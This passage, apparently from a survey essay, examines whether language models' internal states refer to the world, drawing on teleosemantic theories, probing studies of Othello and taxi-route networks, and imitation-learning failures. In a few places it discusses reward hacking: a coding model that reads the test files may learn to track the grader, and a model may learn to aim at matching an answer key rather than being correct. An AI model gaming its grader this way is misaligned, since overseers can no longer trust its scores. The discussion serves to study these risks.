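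Coelho Mollo and Millière's argument from prediction alone is more tentative. The same situation can be described in many ways. "Anna beat Ben", "Ben lost to Anna" and "Anna knocked Ben out" all report the same result, and each affects what is likely to come next, such as who plays in the final. A network could memorise what follows each sentence, or it could keep track of who won and reuse that for every wording. Tracking the winner takes fewer parameters, and the saving grows with the number of wordings. Training on prediction therefore favours states that track the situation behind the text. Dretske's point about learned cues supports this, since a state that responds to any number of wordings seems to be about what they have in common. Coelho Mollo and Millière limit the claim to some domains, and their best evidence comes from networks trained on the moves of board games, where fixed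 rules determine which continuations are legal.

Coelho Mollo and Millière also suggest that a prompt might give a network's states a temporary function that involves the world. If a prompt gives a pretrained model several examples of colour words paired with points in a colour space, the model can often continue the pattern. Some research suggests that networks do this by running something like a learning process while processing the prompt. This is the weakest part of the case. The heart got its function by persisting because it succeeded, and the states of a single pass through the network do not persist for that reason.

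Williams approaches prediction with a different theory, in which representation depends on a match in structure between internal states and the things they represent. Such matches are easy to find, so Williams also requires that the system exploit the match and that this explain its success at some task. Language models respond to similar colour words with similar patterns of activity, and these similarities roughly mirror those between the colours themselves. But people's use of colour words may mirror the colours too, in which case a network that tracked only the usage would match the colours as a by-product. To show that a language model represents colours, one would need a task at which it succeeds because its states match the colours, and not just because they match the usage.

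### Token or world, score or task

Both training signals leave two candidates for what a state is about, one near and one far. A state selected by prediction might be about upcoming tokens or the world the text describes, and a state selected by reinforcement learning might be about the score or the task.

The mathematics of training seems to favour the near candidates. Let Δθ be the change that a training step makes to the weights, starting from given weights. Let *u* be the training text, *w* the state of the world it describes, *x* a prompt, *y* the model's output, *R* its score, and *T* whether the output really accomplished the task. Then

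$$P(\Delta\theta \mid u, w) = P(\Delta\theta \mid u)$$

$$P(\Delta\theta \mid x, y, R, T) = P(\Delta\theta \mid x, y, R)$$

The world makes no further difference to the training update once the text is fixed, and real success at the task makes none once the output and score are fixed. One might conclude that training can select states only for tracking tokens and scores.

But the same reasoning applies to the frog. The fly affects the detector only through the pattern on the retina, and it affects the frog's survival only through the nutrients in the gut. If the argument worked, no animal could represent anything outside its own body. The equations are correct, but they do not determine what the states represent.

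The score also plays a different role from the token. Its counterpart in evolution is the number of offspring the frog leaves, and nobody thinks the frog's detector means *offspring*. Reproduction explains why the detector persisted, but the detector is about something it had to track for the frog to reproduce. Similarly, the states that reinforcement learning keeps are about whatever they tracked that led to good scores, and usually not about the score itself. An exception arises when the model can get information about the scoring. For example, a coding model that can open the file of tests may have a state that predicts whether its program will pass, and training could keep that state because it carries information about the grader.

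In training, state *C* became active for drafts that were correct and agreed with the answer key. None of the four philosophers wrote about answer keys, so what follows extends their theories to this case.

On Neander's theory, *C* is unlikely to refer to the key, because the model never receives the key. The digits in the question and the draft activate *C*, so *C* must be about some property of the draft in relation to the question. That property might be correctness, or something rougher that usually goes with it, such as ending in the right digit. (A state that depended only on the last digit would respond to 112 just as it does to 102.) For *C* to be about the key, information about the key would have to reach the model during training and affect *C*.

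Millikan's theory supports the opposite conclusion, that *C* refers to agreement with the key. A draft that *C* favoured earned its score because it agreed with the key. Correctness mattered only because the key was accurate, much as darkness mattered to the frog only because dark specks were food. One can reply that a complete explanation would also mention that someone had worked out the sums properly, and so would include correctness. The same choice arises for Shea's theory. Agreement explains success most directly if training stabilised agreement with the key, but correctness does if training stabilised getting sums right.

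On Dretske's account, what *C* refers to depends on when *C* formed, which researchers can investigate. Suppose pretraining had already produced *C* from text in which people complain about misprinted answer keys. *C* would then have indicated correctness even where the key was wrong, and reinforcement learning would have recruited a state that already indicated correctness. If *C* first formed during reinforcement learning on an accurate key, it has no history of indicating correctness where the key was wrong, and the account favors neither candidate.

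These answers follow a different pattern from the ones for the frog. Neander's theory gives the frog the less useful content, *small dark moving thing*, but here it tends to exclude the proxy. Millikan's theory gives the frog *food*, which is what matters to it, but here it tends to favor agreement with the key. Developers therefore can't tell whether a model's goal is safe just from the claim that its states are about what training selected them for. They also have to choose a version of the theory, and that choice was controversial long before anyone applied these theories to AI.

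### Whose success is it?

*How Do We Ground 'Grounding'?* (Cojocariu, 2026) is the most direct attack on the case for grounded language models. Cojocariu accepts that training involves real selection but asks what the selection is for. A frog whose detector misfires goes hungry, so the world it represents also determines whether it succeeds. A language model's states, however, persist because they lead to adequate language. Human raters do care about facts, but in Cojocariu's view this connects the raters to the world, not the model. A rater judges text by comparing it with her own beliefs, and the model receives only a number, so its standard of success is derived from hers.

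Cojocariu also distinguishes causal ancestry from causal coupling. The frog's detector is coupled to the fly, so it stops responding when the fly disappears. A model's states about fire descend from fires that people once wrote about, but no present fire controls them. Cojocariu imagines settlers who take an Earth-trained model to Mars. The settlers gradually adjust how they use "heavy" and "outside" to the low gravity and lethal air, but the model still suggests stepping outside for fresh air.

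The Mars case is weaker evidence than it seems. Someone who gives bad advice about a place they have never visited may be referring to that place and getting it wrong, and a theory of misrepresentation should allow for such errors. The model's ignorance can also be corrected, because its prompt can include its location, and a current model that learned it was on Mars would be unlikely to recommend going outside for air. On coupling, the uranium example suggests that people can think about things they have no direct contact with. Cojocariu could reply that people have direct contact with other things and build on it, and Coelho Mollo and Millière agree that complete dependence on others sets language models apart from animals.

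The point about raters is harder to dismiss, but it applies to some kinds of training more than others. When a checker runs a program that the model wrote, the score depends on what the program does, and nobody has to judge the text. Coelho Mollo and Millière also describe recent robot models that learn from images, language and records of movement together. Some of these models' states persist because they help the robot choose actions that "make the world come out a certain way". In such cases it is hard to argue that training selects only for adequate language.

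Cojocariu would probably not count this as grounding either. On Cojocariu's account, grounding also requires a history of encounters that matter to the organism, and adding a camera to a system trained in parallel on batches of data would not supply one. This requirement looks too strong if encounters matter only when they carry a risk of death. A person who learns a video game develops states that track its hidden rules because tracking them raises the score, even though the player's survival doesn't depend on it. If encounters must instead matter through conscious experience, Cojocariu's theory of reference differs from teleosemantics, which was meant to explain content without assuming experience.

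A related objection is that the designers' purposes alone fix what the model's concepts refer to. In a comment on the 2026 post, Wojciech Kryszak asks how a fine-tuned model differs from an industrial controller that engineers have tuned to hold a machine at a steady speed. In both cases, people decide what counts as success. Another commenter, Wolfgang Stegemann, argues that meaning comes from outside the model in any case, through the people who write the text, set the training targets and interpret the outputs.

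One reply is that selection is still real when people arrange it. Dairy farmers decided which cows to breed, but large udders still persisted because they gave more milk. Similarly, developers chose the data and the grader, and training then kept whichever states helped, so no one chose state *C* the way an engineer chooses a controller's settings. The controller may also have content of a very simple kind, and many teleosemanticists would accept that.

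The developer's purpose can differ from what training selects for. A developer who trains a model on an answer key wants correct answers. If that purpose fixed what *C* is about, *C* would be about correctness even in a model that reliably repeats the key's misprints. Describing such a model as malfunctioning would not help anyone predict what it will do next. What training rewarded is a better guide, though an imperfect one.

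### Identical weights and alien contents

Philosophers use a thought experiment called Swampman to illustrate an odd consequence of teleosemantics. Lightning strikes a swamp and happens to assemble an exact duplicate of a living person. The duplicate walks and talks like the person, but teleosemantics implies that its states are about nothing because it has no history. Coelho Mollo and Millière accept that the same is true of a "Swamp LLM", a network whose random starting weights happen to equal those of a trained model. They add that even brief fine-tuning would begin to give its states functions.

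A variant they discuss is more relevant to the two training signals. One model goes through pretraining and fine-tuning. Another goes through only pretraining and, by extraordinary coincidence, ends up with exactly the same weights. Coelho Mollo and Millière conclude that any states grounded by fine-tuning in the first model are ungrounded in the second. Yet both models assign the same probability to every output in every situation, and a probe would give the same results on both.

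The coincidence will never happen, but the case shows that, if the theory is right, changing the training signal can change what a state refers to without changing anything the model does. A developer who worries about goals, however, wants to know what the model will do when the key has a misprint, and that depends only on the weights and the input. The history is still useful as evidence, because in practice different training produces different weights. For example, a developer who learns that a model could read the grader's files during training has good reason to check whether it learned to use them. The theory of content only suggests where to look, and the developer needs the check to find out.

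At the end of their 2026 post, Coelho Mollo and Millière raise the possibility that a model's contents are partly or wholly "alien". Its states formed under pressures that no animal has faced, so they may track features that matter for prediction, reward or control but don't match human categories. For example, *fly*, *food* and *small dark moving thing* are all human concepts, and the frog's detector may not correspond exactly to any of them. Similarly, *C* might be about some mixture of neat working, familiar-looking numbers and a confident tone that happened to accompany high scores, rather than about correctness or agreement with the key. A probe trained on examples that a researcher has labelled correct and incorrect could read such a state with high accuracy, and the researcher would naturally call it the model's concept of correctness.

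## What prediction alone builds inside a model

It is hard to tell whether a probe for *C* in a large language model detects correctness or some mixture of things that accompanied it in training, because nobody can list all of those things. Researchers have therefore studied small networks trained only to predict sequences from a board game, a street map or a solar system. They know the true state of the game, map or solar system at every step, so they can compare it with the network's activations.

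### Training a probe and checking it

To train a probe, researchers run a finished network on many inputs, record its activations at one layer and label each recording with the fact they are looking for. They leave the network's weights alone and fit only the probe. A linear probe has the form

$$p(\text{answer} \mid x) = \mathrm{softmax}(Wx)$$

where *x* is the list of activations, *W* is a table of adjustable numbers, and softmax turns scores into probabilities that add up to 1. Each row of *W* is a direction in the space of activations, and the probe chooses the answer whose direction gives the highest score. A nonlinear probe uses a small neural network instead of *W*. In both cases, what counts is accuracy on inputs that the researchers kept out of the fitting.

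A probe's high accuracy doesn't show that training put the information in the network. A network with random weights scrambles its input without erasing it, so a probe can still recover some of it. Researchers fit the same kind of probe to an untrained copy of the network and compare the two accuracies. In 2019 John Hewitt and Percy Liang introduced another check, the control task, in which the probe is trained on arbitrary labels. If it learns those nearly as well as the real ones, its accuracy on the real labels reflects the probe's capacity more than the information in the network.

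These controls don't show that the network uses the information, so researchers also edit the activations until the probe indicates a different fact, then check whether the network's output matches that fact. This is stronger evidence than a probe reading alone, because editing a state the network doesn't use would not change its output. These edits also need controls, such as an equally large edit in a random direction, because any large enough disturbance can change the output. *Low-Rank Dynamics-Effective Latent Carriers for Counterfactual Rollout in Learned World Models* (2026) adds that an edit should change the targeted information without corrupting the rest.

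### A board recovered from lists of moves

The founding experiment used Othello, a two-player game on a 64-square board. On each move, a player places a disc to trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a line between two of the player's own, and the trapped discs change colour. A disc can change colour many times, so a list of moves does not directly show what the board looks like.

In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained an eight-layer network called Othello-GPT to predict the next move from the moves so far. Its vocabulary had 60 tokens, one for each square that players can choose, and nothing in its starting weights indicated which squares were neighbours. One version learned from about 140,000 human championship games, and another from 20 million games of random legal moves generated by a program. The top prediction was illegal 5.17% of the time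 for the championship version and 0.01% for the random-game version, compared with 93.29% for an untrained network. Memorised games could not explain the low error rates, because the rate was still only 0.02% when the researchers chose one of the four possible opening moves and removed every game that began with it from the training data.

They then trained probes to report whether each square was empty, black or white. The table gives the lowest error at any layer.

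| Network | Linear probe | Nonlinear probe |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 26.7% | 25.4% |
| Championship games | 23.6% | 9.4% |
| Random games | 20.4% | 1.7% |

When the trained and untrained networks are compared, only the nonlinear probes give good evidence that training built a representation of the board. The comparison is needed because a probe that always answered "empty" would be wrong about 47% of the time, so the untrained network's 25.4% error rate could look like evidence of a board on its own.

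For the intervention, Li and colleagues chose a square and adjusted the activations in small steps until the probe classified it as holding a different disc. They repeated this at each later layer, because those layers also received unedited information about the old board. If the edited board had ten legal moves, they compared these with the network's ten most probable moves and counted each missing legal move and each included illegal move as an error. Measured against the edited board, the network's predictions averaged 2.68 errors before the edit and 0.12 after it, over 1,000 cases. In another 1,000 cases, which used boards that legal play can never produce, the average fell from 2.59 errors to 0.06. These cases are more convincing because the network cannot have been trained on any game that passed through such a board.

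### Squares coded as mine or yours

The weak linear probes turned out to be asking about the wrong property. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found that the network codes a disc by whether it belongs to the player whose turn it is. For an occupied square, let *m* be +1 if the disc is that player's and −1 if it is the opponent's. Let *t* be +1 on Black's turns and −1 on White's. The colour *c*, with +1 for black, is then

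$$c = m\,t$$

If a direction in the activations tracks *m*, a high value means black on Black's turns and white on White's. When a linear probe for colour is fitted to all turns at once, these two meanings cancel out. The probe can still distinguish empty squares, but its colour predictions for the 47% that are occupied would be no better than chance. That would give an error of about 23.5%, close to what Li and colleagues found.

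With the labels "mine", "yours" and "empty", a linear probe reached 99.6% accuracy, while the best linear probe for colour reached 75%. Editing also became simpler, because Nanda and colleagues could turn one of the opponent's discs into the current player's by adding a multiple of the "mine" direction for that square at every layer. The average number of errors fell from 2.72 to 0.10, about as low as with the more elaborate method. The same addition makes a disc black on one turn and white on the next, which shows that the direction stands for ownership and not colour.

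Nobody designed the network to code discs by ownership. The researchers first looked for black and white because those are the colours of the discs. But the rules of Othello treat both players alike, so a network that codes ownership can use one rule for legal moves instead of the two it would need if it coded colour. This is a mild example of a possibility Coelho Mollo and Millière raised, that a model's contents are alien to us. The ownership code contains all the information a colour code would, if you also know whose turn it is. But a researcher who had tried only linear probes for colour would have concluded that the network barely represented the board. Similarly, if a probe for "correct" fails on a language model, the model may still track correctness in other terms.

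The result has held up. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven language models on the game and found that all of them learned the layout of the board. In *MetaOthello*, Chawla, Hall and Lovato (2026) trained one network on both ordinary Othello and a copy with the squares' names scrambled. Before any rotation, the directions for the two boards had a similarity of only 0.03, where 1 means identical. After a rotation, their similarity was 0.98, compared with 0.68 for randomly shuffled directions given the same treatment. So the arrangement of the board's directions depends on how moves relate to one another and hardly at all on the squares' names.

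Chawla and colleagues also mixed games with different rules for flipping discs, so that the same list of moves could lead to different boards. They found a signal in the middle layers that indicated which game was being played, and altering it could change which rules the network applied to an ambiguous opening.

The network uses more than the board, however. Nanda and colleagues found that, late in the game, the correct legal moves often appeared at an earlier layer than the complete board, possibly because a simpler shortcut is enough when few squares are empty. Edits to the board still worked in those positions, so the network apparently combines the two methods.

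### Place, time and colour in language models

The evidence from ordinary text is less complete, because nobody can write down the whole state of the world that the text describes. Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark found that projecting a language model's activations for place names onto a suitable plane produces a map of the world, a result that Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) cite in *From Kepler to Newton*. Gurnee and Tegmark also found representations of time. Li and colleagues cite a finding by Mostafa Abdou and others that the activations for colour words in BERT, an early language model, have a geometry related to a standard three-dimensional colour space.

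These findings show that text contains much information about places, dates and colours, and prediction is enough for a network to extract it. They are weaker evidence about what the states represent. People mention Lyon more often with Grenoble than with Osaka, so a network that tracked only which names occur together could end up with something like a map. To test whether the map represents location, one would have to change a city's position in the activations and see whether the model's answers about distance and direction changed to match.

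### Good directions and a bad street map

Predicting legal moves well is also weaker evidence of a world model than it seems. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) imagine a version of Connect Four with seven columns that each hold 1,000 discs, played until the board is full. A program that picks columns at random, without tracking the board, makes a legal move in more than 99% of positions because columns are rarely full. They therefore proposed two tests that use continuations longer than one move. The compression test checks whether the network allows the same continuations after two sequences that lead to the same state. The distinction test checks whether, after two sequences that lead to different states, the network captures the differences in which continuations are legal.

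The tested networks were trained on taxi routes through Manhattan, on a map with 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. Each sequence gave an origin, a destination and a list of compass directions. One network learned from shortest routes, another from shortest routes on maps with slightly altered distances, and a third from random walks. Almost all of the next turns they predicted were legal, and 97% of the routes from the first network were the shortest possible. A probe could read the taxi's current intersection from each network more than 90% of the time.

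On compression, however, the networks scored 0.10, 0.05 and 0.50, where a true map would score 1. When Vafa and colleagues drew the street map implied by the random-walk network's routes, it contained streets that ran in impossible directions or passed over other streets. A map they drew from correct routes with random errors added at the network's error rate was much closer to the real Manhattan. The shortest-route network produced valid routes 99% of the time, but only 66% when the researchers forced detours by replacing 1% of its turns with the legal turn it ranked lowest, and 6% when they replaced 10%.

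In *World Modeling in Transformers*, a 2026 reply, Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas examined the same random-walk network and found a direction in its activations for each intersection. For 99.6% of intersections, these directions identified the taxi's current position at least 90% of the time on new rides. To test whether the network used the directions, they took a taxi one move from its destination and edited its position in the activations to another intersection, also one move away but requiring a different turn. In 200 such scenes, the network chose the correct turn for the new position 93% of the time. It chose that turn 8% of the time when they used the directions of random intersections, and never without the edit.

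According to Beckmann and colleagues, a network with a good map still produces impossible streets because it loses track of where the taxi is. The directions for thousands of intersections share a small part of the network's activation space, so they overlap. When the signal for the true position weakens, another intersection's direction can become the strongest, and the network proposes a turn that is legal there but not where the taxi is. This happens mostly late in long rides that are still far from their destination. Such states made up 5.4% of the test but only 0.1% of the training data. The errors are therefore concentrated in these states, whereas those in Vafa and colleagues' comparison were evenly scattered. This difference may explain why the network's errors distorted the map so much more.

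The compression score also seems to measure something other than whether the network recognises that two routes end in the same place. Beckmann and colleagues found that both routes decoded to the correct shared intersection in all 146 pairs they examined, although 94 of the pairs failed the compression test. But their explanation may be incomplete. When they continuously strengthened the signal for the correct position, compression rose from 0.52 to 0.69 and success on a severe detour test rose from 63% to 72%, well short of what a perfect map would allow.

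Even after the reply, the criticism still applies to the networks trained on shortest routes. In the table, the first two columns of figures come from Vafa and colleagues and the last from Beckmann and colleagues.

| Training routes | Compression score | Valid routes with 10% of turns replaced | Intersections read at least 90% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 0.10 | 6% | 12.7% |
| Shortest, altered distances | 0.05 | 4% | 17.1% |
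| Random walks | 0.50 | 100% | 99.6% |

All three networks learned by prediction, so the differences probably come mainly from what the training sequences covered, though the shortest-route network was also smaller. The pattern was similar in Othello, where the network trained on random games did well on both of Vafa and colleagues' tests and the one trained on championship games did poorly. Experts avoid bad moves and drivers avoid pointless turns, so records of their games and routes contain few examples of what happens after such a move or turn. Human text could have the same problem, since people mostly write down what worked, but it is much more varied than a set of taxi routes and includes many accounts of mistakes.

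What a model is trained to predict matters less than the data but still makes a difference. Teoh, Tomar and colleagues (2025), in *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models*, point out that a transformer, the architecture behind most language models, can access every earlier token. Next-token training therefore does not specifically push it to summarise the past in a single state. They added a loss that trains the network to predict its own next internal state. Beckmann and colleagues compared small random-walk networks with and without this addition, and found that a probe could recover 95% of street connections with it and 82% without it.

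### Orbits and the law of gravity

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) examined how a network learns a new task, instead of reading its states. When given a little data about the task, a network that has learned how a world works should generalise in accordance with that world. They call this tendency an inductive bias.

They trained a network on the positions of planets in ten million simulated solar systems. Its predictions were almost perfect, with an *R*<sup>2</sup> above 0.9999 (*R*<sup>2</sup> is the share of the variation that the predictions account for). They then fine-tuned it to predict the gravitational force on each planet and searched for the simplest formula that fitted its answers. Newton's law says that the force depends on the two masses and the distance between them:

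$$F \propto \frac{m_1 m_2}{r^2}$$

The search found a different law for each of five samples of solar systems, and none resembled Newton's. One of them was

$$F \propto \cos\big(\cos(2.19\, m_1)\big)$$

which doesn't even contain the distance. The same procedure recovered the right law every time from a model that had received the true masses, positions and velocities.

Liu and colleagues traced part of this failure to how Vafa and colleagues had encoded the first network's data. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and given each bin its own token. Neighbouring bins started with unrelated vectors, and even after training, a linear probe could recover a bin's position with an *R*<sup>2</sup> of only 0.86. A network that represents position this imprecisely would struggle to compute a distance, let alone a force. Liu and colleagues therefore trained networks on plain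 numbers and added noise to the inputs so that small errors would not build up.

What these networks represented depended on how much of the past they received. When a network received the last 100 positions, linear probes recovered the shape of the orbit's ellipse with an *R*<sup>2</sup> of about 0.998 and the force with about 0.9. When it received only the last two, they recovered the ellipse with about 0.9 and the force with 0.999. The first network resembles Kepler, who described the paths of the planets, and the second resembles Newton, who explained them. The Kepler-like network also predicted more accurately, so good prediction does not by itself favour the deeper theory.

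Liu and colleagues, though, used simpler orbits and looked for forces with probes, whereas Vafa and colleagues tested how a network handled a new task. Both sets of findings could be true, because a network could contain the force and still generalise badly from a few examples. This may be what happens in Othello, where Vafa and colleagues found that networks tend to treat different boards alike when the same moves are legal on both. When they fine-tuned networks to report the board, some reported a wrong board that had the right set of legal moves. In the taxi network, too, intersections with the same legal moves have similar directions. If Othello networks are organised in the same way, a little fine-tuning might pick up the large differences between boards with different legal moves and miss the small differences between boards with the same ones.

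A network may be unable to predict how the present state will change even if a probe can read that state accurately from it. In *Understanding the Limits of Latent World Models*, Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider (2026) corrupted the rules of motion in an experiment with a simulated cart and pole, and probes still read the state perfectly.

### When two things always go together

If the answer key is accurate, a probe for *C* cannot separate correctness from agreement with the key, and neither can an intervention on the same examples. If adding the probe's direction makes the model submit a draft it would otherwise have rejected, that shows the model uses the state, but not whether it uses it as a sign of correctness or of agreement with the key.

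Properties that merely tend to go together are also easy to confuse. In Liu and colleagues' long-memory network, a probe for force reached about 0.9, although the ellipse fitted better. A researcher who had looked only for force might have concluded that the network had a slightly imperfect model of gravity. Finding out which property a state follows requires cases where the candidate properties differ, as ownership and colour do on every second move of Othello. For *C*, they differ on questions where the answer key has a misprint.

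Some candidates for what a state refers to match in every case, so collecting more cases cannot separate them. Once the rules are fixed, the list of moves determines the Othello board, so a state that tracks the board also tracks a fact about the list. We need a theory of reference to choose between these two descriptions, for example one based on what training selected the state to do. Under such theories, representing the board more accurately does not guarantee a stronger claim to refer to it. The championship network was trained on games between people, so a chain of use connects its tokens to squares where players placed discs. The random-game network represents the board more accurately and makes fewer illegal moves, but a program generated all of its games, so there were never any discs for its states to refer to.

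## What a system learns by acting that it cannot learn by watching

The Othello and taxi networks learned from records of moves that someone or something else had made. Training on more varied records can fix some of their faults, as training on random walks did for the taxi network. Other faults remain however large and varied the records are, because what an action reveals about the world depends on who chose it and what they knew.

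### Seeing an action and doing it

A low reading on a barometer is a sign that a storm is coming, unless someone has pushed the needle down by hand. The computer scientist Judea Pearl introduced a notation for this difference. P(storm | low) is the probability of a storm given that someone sees a low reading, while P(storm | do(low)) is the probability given that someone has set the reading to low.

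To calculate a probability that contains "do", one draws a diagram with an arrow from each cause to its effects, then deletes every arrow that points to the variable someone has set. If someone sets a barometer's needle by hand, air pressure no longer moves it, so the needle carries no information about the weather. The arrows from the needle to its effects remain, so a sailor who trusts the reading will still stay in port. The edits to Othello-GPT's activations were interventions in the same sense, because the researchers set a state instead of waiting for a game to produce it.

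A network trained only to predict records sees the actions in them but never acts during training, so nothing in its training distinguishes seeing an action from taking one.

### Two levers

Suppose a gambling machine has two levers, one that pays out 90% of the time and one that pays out 10%. The better lever varies from machine to machine, but an expert knows which it is and always pulls it. A network receives recordings of the expert at many machines, with no sign of which lever was good, and learns to predict the pulls and payouts. It soon predicts as well as anyone could, having learned that the expert pulls left half the time and that 90% of the pulls pay out.

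Now the network has to play. At a new machine it imitates the expert by choosing according to its own prediction, which means that it pulls a lever at random. Let *a* be the lever it pulled and θ the good one. If the network treats the pull as one more thing the expert did, Bayes' rule gives

$$P(\theta = a \mid a) = \frac{\tfrac12 \times 1}{\tfrac12 \times 1 + \tfrac12 \times 0} = 1$$

The network now predicts a 90% chance of a payout, as if it had certainly chosen the good lever, but the real chance is 50%. Losses don't correct this prediction, because every unpaid pull in the recordings was bad luck on the good lever. The network therefore keeps pulling the same lever. Half of such networks are stuck on the good lever and half on the bad one, so their pulls pay out 50% of the time on average.

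A learner that treats the pull as its own intervention deletes the arrow from the good lever to the pull. Its random choice then carries no information about the machine, and its belief stays at 50-50 until it sees the result. After a payout,

$$P(\theta = a \mid \mathrm{do}(a), \text{payout}) = \frac{\tfrac12 \times 0.9}{\tfrac12 \times 0.9 + \tfrac12 \times 0.1} = 0.9$$

If the lever doesn't pay, the figure falls to 0.1. Suppose the learner then chooses each lever with the probability that it is the good one. The learner's chance of a payout rises from 50% on the first pull to about 76% on the second, and approaches 90% with further pulls.

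Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021) call the imitator's mistake a delusion in *Shaking the foundations*. Their own minimal example has two boxes, one with a prize and one with a frog. In both examples, the mistake comes from a hidden confounder, a variable that influences both the expert's action and its result.

They also simulated a machine with five levers and an expert who pulls the best one only 60% of the time and each of the others 10%. The best lever pays out 75% of the time and the others 25%. Two of the three imitators that treated their own pulls as evidence settled on a wrong lever, and one of them pulled it in 19 of 20 rounds. All three learners that treated their pulls as interventions came to favour the best lever. Six runs is a small sample, but the arithmetic explains the result. The expert is six times as likely to pull a lever if it is the best one, and the best lever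 is a third as likely as the others to fail to pay. So when an imitator treats its own pulls as evidence, each unpaid pull doubles the odds that the lever it pulled is better than any other given lever.

Ortega and colleagues apply this to language models because people who write text usually know things the text leaves out. They imagine a restaurant's chatbot that guesses cheeseburgers are on the menu, then treats its own sentence as evidence that they are. The effect should be small when the prompt supplies the missing information and large when the prompt is ambiguous.

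More recordings would not fix the lever network, because it already predicts the expert perfectly. Ortega and colleagues propose letting the learner act, having the expert reveal what they would have done, and training the learner towards that choice. The expert has to be present because a recording doesn't show what they would do after an action they didn't take. RL should also work. Over many machines, a network earns more in the runs where it abandons a lever that keeps failing, so training makes switching more likely. But the network could also learn without reward, by predicting the payouts of its own pulls. It would find that its first pulls pay half the time, not 90% of the time. In terms of the two-by-two table, the fix therefore comes from acting and not from being scored.

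### The brake light

An imitator can go wrong even when it sees everything the expert sees. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) illustrates this with a network that learns to drive by copying a person. The network sees the road and the dashboard, which has a light that comes on when the driver brakes. In the recordings, the light predicts braking very well, because a driver who is braking now will usually still be braking a moment later. The network therefore learns to brake when the light is on. When it drives, the light stays off until the car brakes, so the network never starts braking.

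Extra information can make an imitator better at predicting the demonstrator's actions but worse at performing the task. De Haan and colleagues saw this effect in the video game Pong when they added a symbol for the previous action to the screen. They also cite earlier work on driving in a realistic video game. A network that received the car's recent path predicted held-out human driving better than one that did not, but it covered about half the distance and averaged 6.5 collisions instead of 3.4.

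Researchers disagree about how to classify the problem. *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) treats it much like the delusion, with the hazard on the road as a confounder that makes the driver brake, which turns on the light. *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* (2026) notes that others blame the difference between the situations the expert faced and those the imitator faces, but calls the whole family of problems a persistent risk of imitation learning. Its examples include driving networks that keep the car stopped once it has stopped, and robots that tie their actions to the camera's viewpoint and ignore the instruction.

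De Haan and colleagues' remedy uses very little interaction. They train one network while hiding random subsets of its inputs, so it learns a different policy for each subset. They then either ask an expert about the situations where these policies disagree most, or run the policies and keep the one that scores best. In the second version, all the candidate policies come from imitation and reward only selects among them, which is the order of events Dretske called recruitment.

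In the recordings, the state that triggers braking could be about hazards or about the light. The network's own driving separates the two because its actions control the light. But acting can't separate correctness from agreement with an accurate answer key, because the two match for every answer a model tries. Someone would have to change the key to separate them. Interaction therefore helps to settle what a state is about only where the system's actions, or changes to its environment, change one possible referent without changing the other.

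### Mistakes that add up

An imitator also makes ordinary mistakes, and each can take it somewhere the expert never went. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, give a bound that Ross and Bagnell had proved earlier:

$$J(\hat\pi) \le J(\pi^*) + T^2\varepsilon$$

Here *J* is the total cost over *T* steps, with a cost of at most 1 per step, π* is the expert, π̂ is the imitator, and ε is the imitator's error rate in situations the expert reaches. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) informally explains why *T* is squared. Suppose the imitator never recovers from its first mistake. A longer task gives it more chances to make that mistake and leaves more steps to lose afterward. With one error per thousand steps, it loses an average of about 4.9 steps in a 100-step task and about 18.8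 in a 200-step task. If it could recover from each mistake immediately, it would lose only 0.1 and 0.2.

In DAgger, Ross and colleagues' solution, the imitator acts and the expert then says what they would have done in the situations it reached. The imitator is retrained with these answers added to its data. If the expert can recover from a mistake within a few steps, the imitator's total extra error grows roughly in proportion to the length of the task, *T*. The imitator still copies the expert's choices, but its own actions determine the situations in which it needs them.

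Pure imitation is less fragile than the bound suggests. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) analyses the logarithmic loss used in pretraining. It assumes an expert who always does the same thing in the same situation, and an imitator that applies one policy at every step. Under these assumptions, the number of demonstrations the imitator needs grows only in proportion to the length of the task, and access to the expert during training brings no general improvement. If the expert's choices are partly random, the number can grow with the square of the task's length unless mistakes are recoverable. Human writers are partly random in this sense, since two writers rarely continue a sentence in the same way.

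Foster and colleagues also assume that the imitator can represent the expert's policy. The imitator at the two levers can't, because the expert's choice depends on something the imitator never sees. Compounding errors shrink as an imitator becomes more accurate, but the delusion remains even when its predictions are perfect.

### Learning to experiment from records

All the experts so far knew what to do before they acted. An imitator can learn more from records of people finding something out. In the lever example, suppose the recorded expert started out ignorant, tried both levers several times and then stayed with the better one. A network that copied this behaviour would do well on new machines, because the expert's choices would depend only on results that the network can also see.

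Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models*, tested a version of this idea. They trained a network on recordings of an expert who faced five variables with unknown causal links. The expert first changed each variable and observed the effects, then used what it had found to make one variable as large as possible. Variable D never influenced variable E in the recordings, but in the test it was the strongest influence on E, which the network had to raise. The network carried out the experiments itself, discovered the link and came close to the best possible score. Its choices were also closer to the ideal ones than to those produced by simpler rules, such as repeating whichever action had given the highest value.

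This weakens the claim, which Lampinen and colleagues quote from Pearl, that a system fitted to passive data cannot reason about actions and experiments. They point out that the results in a scientific paper are still experimental results for someone who only reads it. Human text contains many such records, from laboratory reports to accounts of how someone found a bug. Their language model, the 70-billion-parameter Chinchilla, had only pretraining. After four worked examples in its prompt, it could find out which property of an object mattered, even when that property had never mattered in the examples. It needed explanations or written-out reasoning in the prompt to do this.

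Another of their experiments is closer to the problem of the answer key. A network learned to pick objects that were the odd one out in colour, shape and texture all at once, so its successes did not show which property mattered. During training it also learned to predict short explanations that mentioned one property, such as shape or texture. When a later test separated the three properties, the network chose the object that was odd in the property the explanations had mentioned. The explanations thus resolved an ambiguity that the recorded choices and successes could not. This supports the suggestion that complaints about misprinted keys could teach a model the difference between being correct and matching the key, although colour, shape and texture are much simpler than correctness.

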